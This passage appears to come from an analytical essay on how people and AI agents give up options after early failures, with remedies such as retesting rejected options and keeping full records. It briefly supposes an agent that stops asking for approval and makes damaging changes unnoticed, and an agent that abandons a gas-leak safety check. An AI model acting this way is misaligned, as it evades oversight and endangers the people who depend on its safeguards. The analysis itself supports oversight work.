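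Whether the excluded applicants can go elsewhere depends on how many employers make the same mistake. Suppose ten employers use separate agents, and each agent independently has a one-in-three chance of wrongly dropping the group. The chance that all ten drop it is 1 in 59,049. If the ten agents work from one shared record, that chance may be as high as one in three, even though the average number of employers that drop the group is the same in both cases.

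Experimenting can also put other people at risk. A delivery robot that tests a shortcut across a busy sidewalk saves its owner time but endangers pedestrians, so the case for restraint is stronger than it would be if only the owner's interests counted. Effects on third parties therefore don't always favor exploration, and someone has to work out who each kind of mistake would harm.

The comparison also depends on how long the agent will go on choosing. Suppose a dropped option has a one-in-four chance of being good, and a good option would gain the agent 0.5 per round. Leaving it alone gives up 0.125 per round on average. Suppose also that one thorough test would show whether the option is good, but has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The average loss from the test is 10, so the missed gains exceed it after 80 rounds. The test is therefore worthwhile for an agent that will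 run for years if money can cover the loss, but few people would accept a test that might kill someone because its average benefit exceeded its average loss.

### Whether people would find the error

Someone looking for mistakes in an agent's work usually starts with what went wrong. An agent that has given up a good option has no further failures or successes with it, and its recent record may look excellent. The agent that stopped asking for approval might finish its work faster than the others, and its damaging changes might go unnoticed for months.

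The early part of the record is more useful because it shows how many times an agent tried a tool before rejecting it. Two agents may now avoid the same tool, one after 50 tries and the other after one. A reviewer who counts the tries can see which rejection deserves a second look. This works only if the developers have kept the full record, because a short summary such as "tool unreliable" omits the evidence behind the rejection.

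People can also test the rejected options themselves. In the good-or-bad example, 800 learners quit, 200 of whom had a good option. Suppose a tester tries each of the 800 options five times and restores those that win at least three times. On average, she recovers 179 of the 200 good options and wrongly restores 62 of the 600 bad ones. The tests lose about 1,000 points in total. The recovered good options then gain a total of about 90 points per round, enough to make up this loss in about a dozen rounds if the agents keep using them.

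This is the best reply to the worry about missing evidence, because the agent doesn't have to take the risk. The tester can use a copy of the company's files, or a closed track, where a bad result does little damage. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to make sure that a child who explores may break an arm but not her neck, and by the time she is on her own she should know which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

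Relying on a person to test options for the agent has limits. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is too complicated to occur to him, and may fail to recognize the danger when he sees it. It may therefore be safer for an agent to ask a person what he would do than to ask him to approve its plan. The person may also rely on the agent for information. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) warns that confident advice from a language model could turn weak early evidence into certainty in the user's mind. Such a user has less reason to test options the agent has dropped.

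When copies of an agent share a memory, their errors are harder to notice but easier to fix. A reviewer can compare copies that keep separate records and see that some dropped an option while others kept it. Copies that share one record all drop the option together, so the reviewer has nothing to compare. But a correction to the shared record reaches every copy at once.

Sharing a record can also prevent the trap, depending on when the copies consult it. If they take turns and consult it before each choice, they learn like a single agent and abandon a good option one time in three. If ten copies instead each try the option once before any of them sees the others' results, the shared record will show more losses than wins only 2 percent of the time. Even if the copies take turns after that, the total chance that they abandon the option is about 5 percent.

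### From people to AI agents

The mathematics carries over to AI agents better than the experiments do. Denrell's proofs don't depend on fear, memory or attention, so they apply to any person or program that averages its results and tries an option less after a disappointment. An epsilon-greedy program, for example, does both by design.

An agent built on a language model may not avoid an action after it fails, so this has to be checked. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports the reverse in six small models that had to call software tools. Once the record included a failed call and its error message, all six became more likely to write exactly the same call again. When the models gave their most probable answer, they wrote the failed call word for word on 19 percent of items, compared with none before the failure.

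Most of this happened because the failed call was already in the text, which made it easier to copy. The error message had little effect. In a programming task, the message did push the models slightly away from the program that had failed, but the tendency to copy was much stronger. The six models in *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies use for demanding work. The larger models in the two-planet task did leave after some losses, though less often than people did.

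*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* describes another difference. In its bandit tasks, small chance differences at the start led to stable preferences that later evidence did little to change. Even the order of the options in the prompt affected the choice. A model can therefore neglect an option that has never failed, or even one it has no information about. The models also explored little where they were most uncertain and information was most useful. A rational learner, by contrast, gives up an option once another try would teach her little.

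Friends and colleagues often get a person to retry things she would otherwise avoid, but an AI agent may never retry what it avoids unless its developers schedule repeat trials.

People also have a rough sense of harm that doesn't depend on the task. A participant in the bee game lost only points, but a real sting hurts regardless of any score. An agent that learns only from a score has no such separate sense of harm. If the score penalizes delays but not damaged records, the agent will learn to avoid delays but not to avoid damaging records.

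The human experiments are therefore a good source of hypotheses about AI agents. But a developer can't use the share of people who fell into the one-feature trap, or the amount by which participants underrated strangers, to estimate how often an agent will abandon a useful tool.

### A case where the argument works

Suppose an agent in a chemistry laboratory chooses how to make a compound. It tries a new method twice, gets poor yields and returns to the standard method, which the laboratory has used safely for years. The new method might have been better, but under some conditions it might also have exploded. The laboratory has plenty of the compound, so a lower yield matters little and affects nobody else. Once a year a chemist tests the rejected methods behind a blast shield.

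In this laboratory the agent does err on the safe side. It stopped because of bad results and went back to something that people had already found to be safe. The missed benefit is small, and the laboratory that misses it is the same one that would have suffered the explosion. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's opinion also checks the decision.

The agent's pessimism does very little to make its error safe. If the standard method gave off a vapor that slowly damaged the workers' lungs, the agent would return to it just as quickly after the same two poor yields. The same kind of learning could lead the agent to give up a slow test for gas leaks after two false alarms, which would make the laboratory more dangerous. And if patients were waiting for the compound, the lower yield would no longer be a small loss, though the agent's record might look the same.

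A developer can check most of these conditions before the agent starts work. She can find out what the agent will do when it declines an option, prevent it from giving up safeguards, and arrange for someone to retest the options it rejects. She can't rely on the agent to notice later that a condition has failed, because it gets no new results from an option it has stopped trying.
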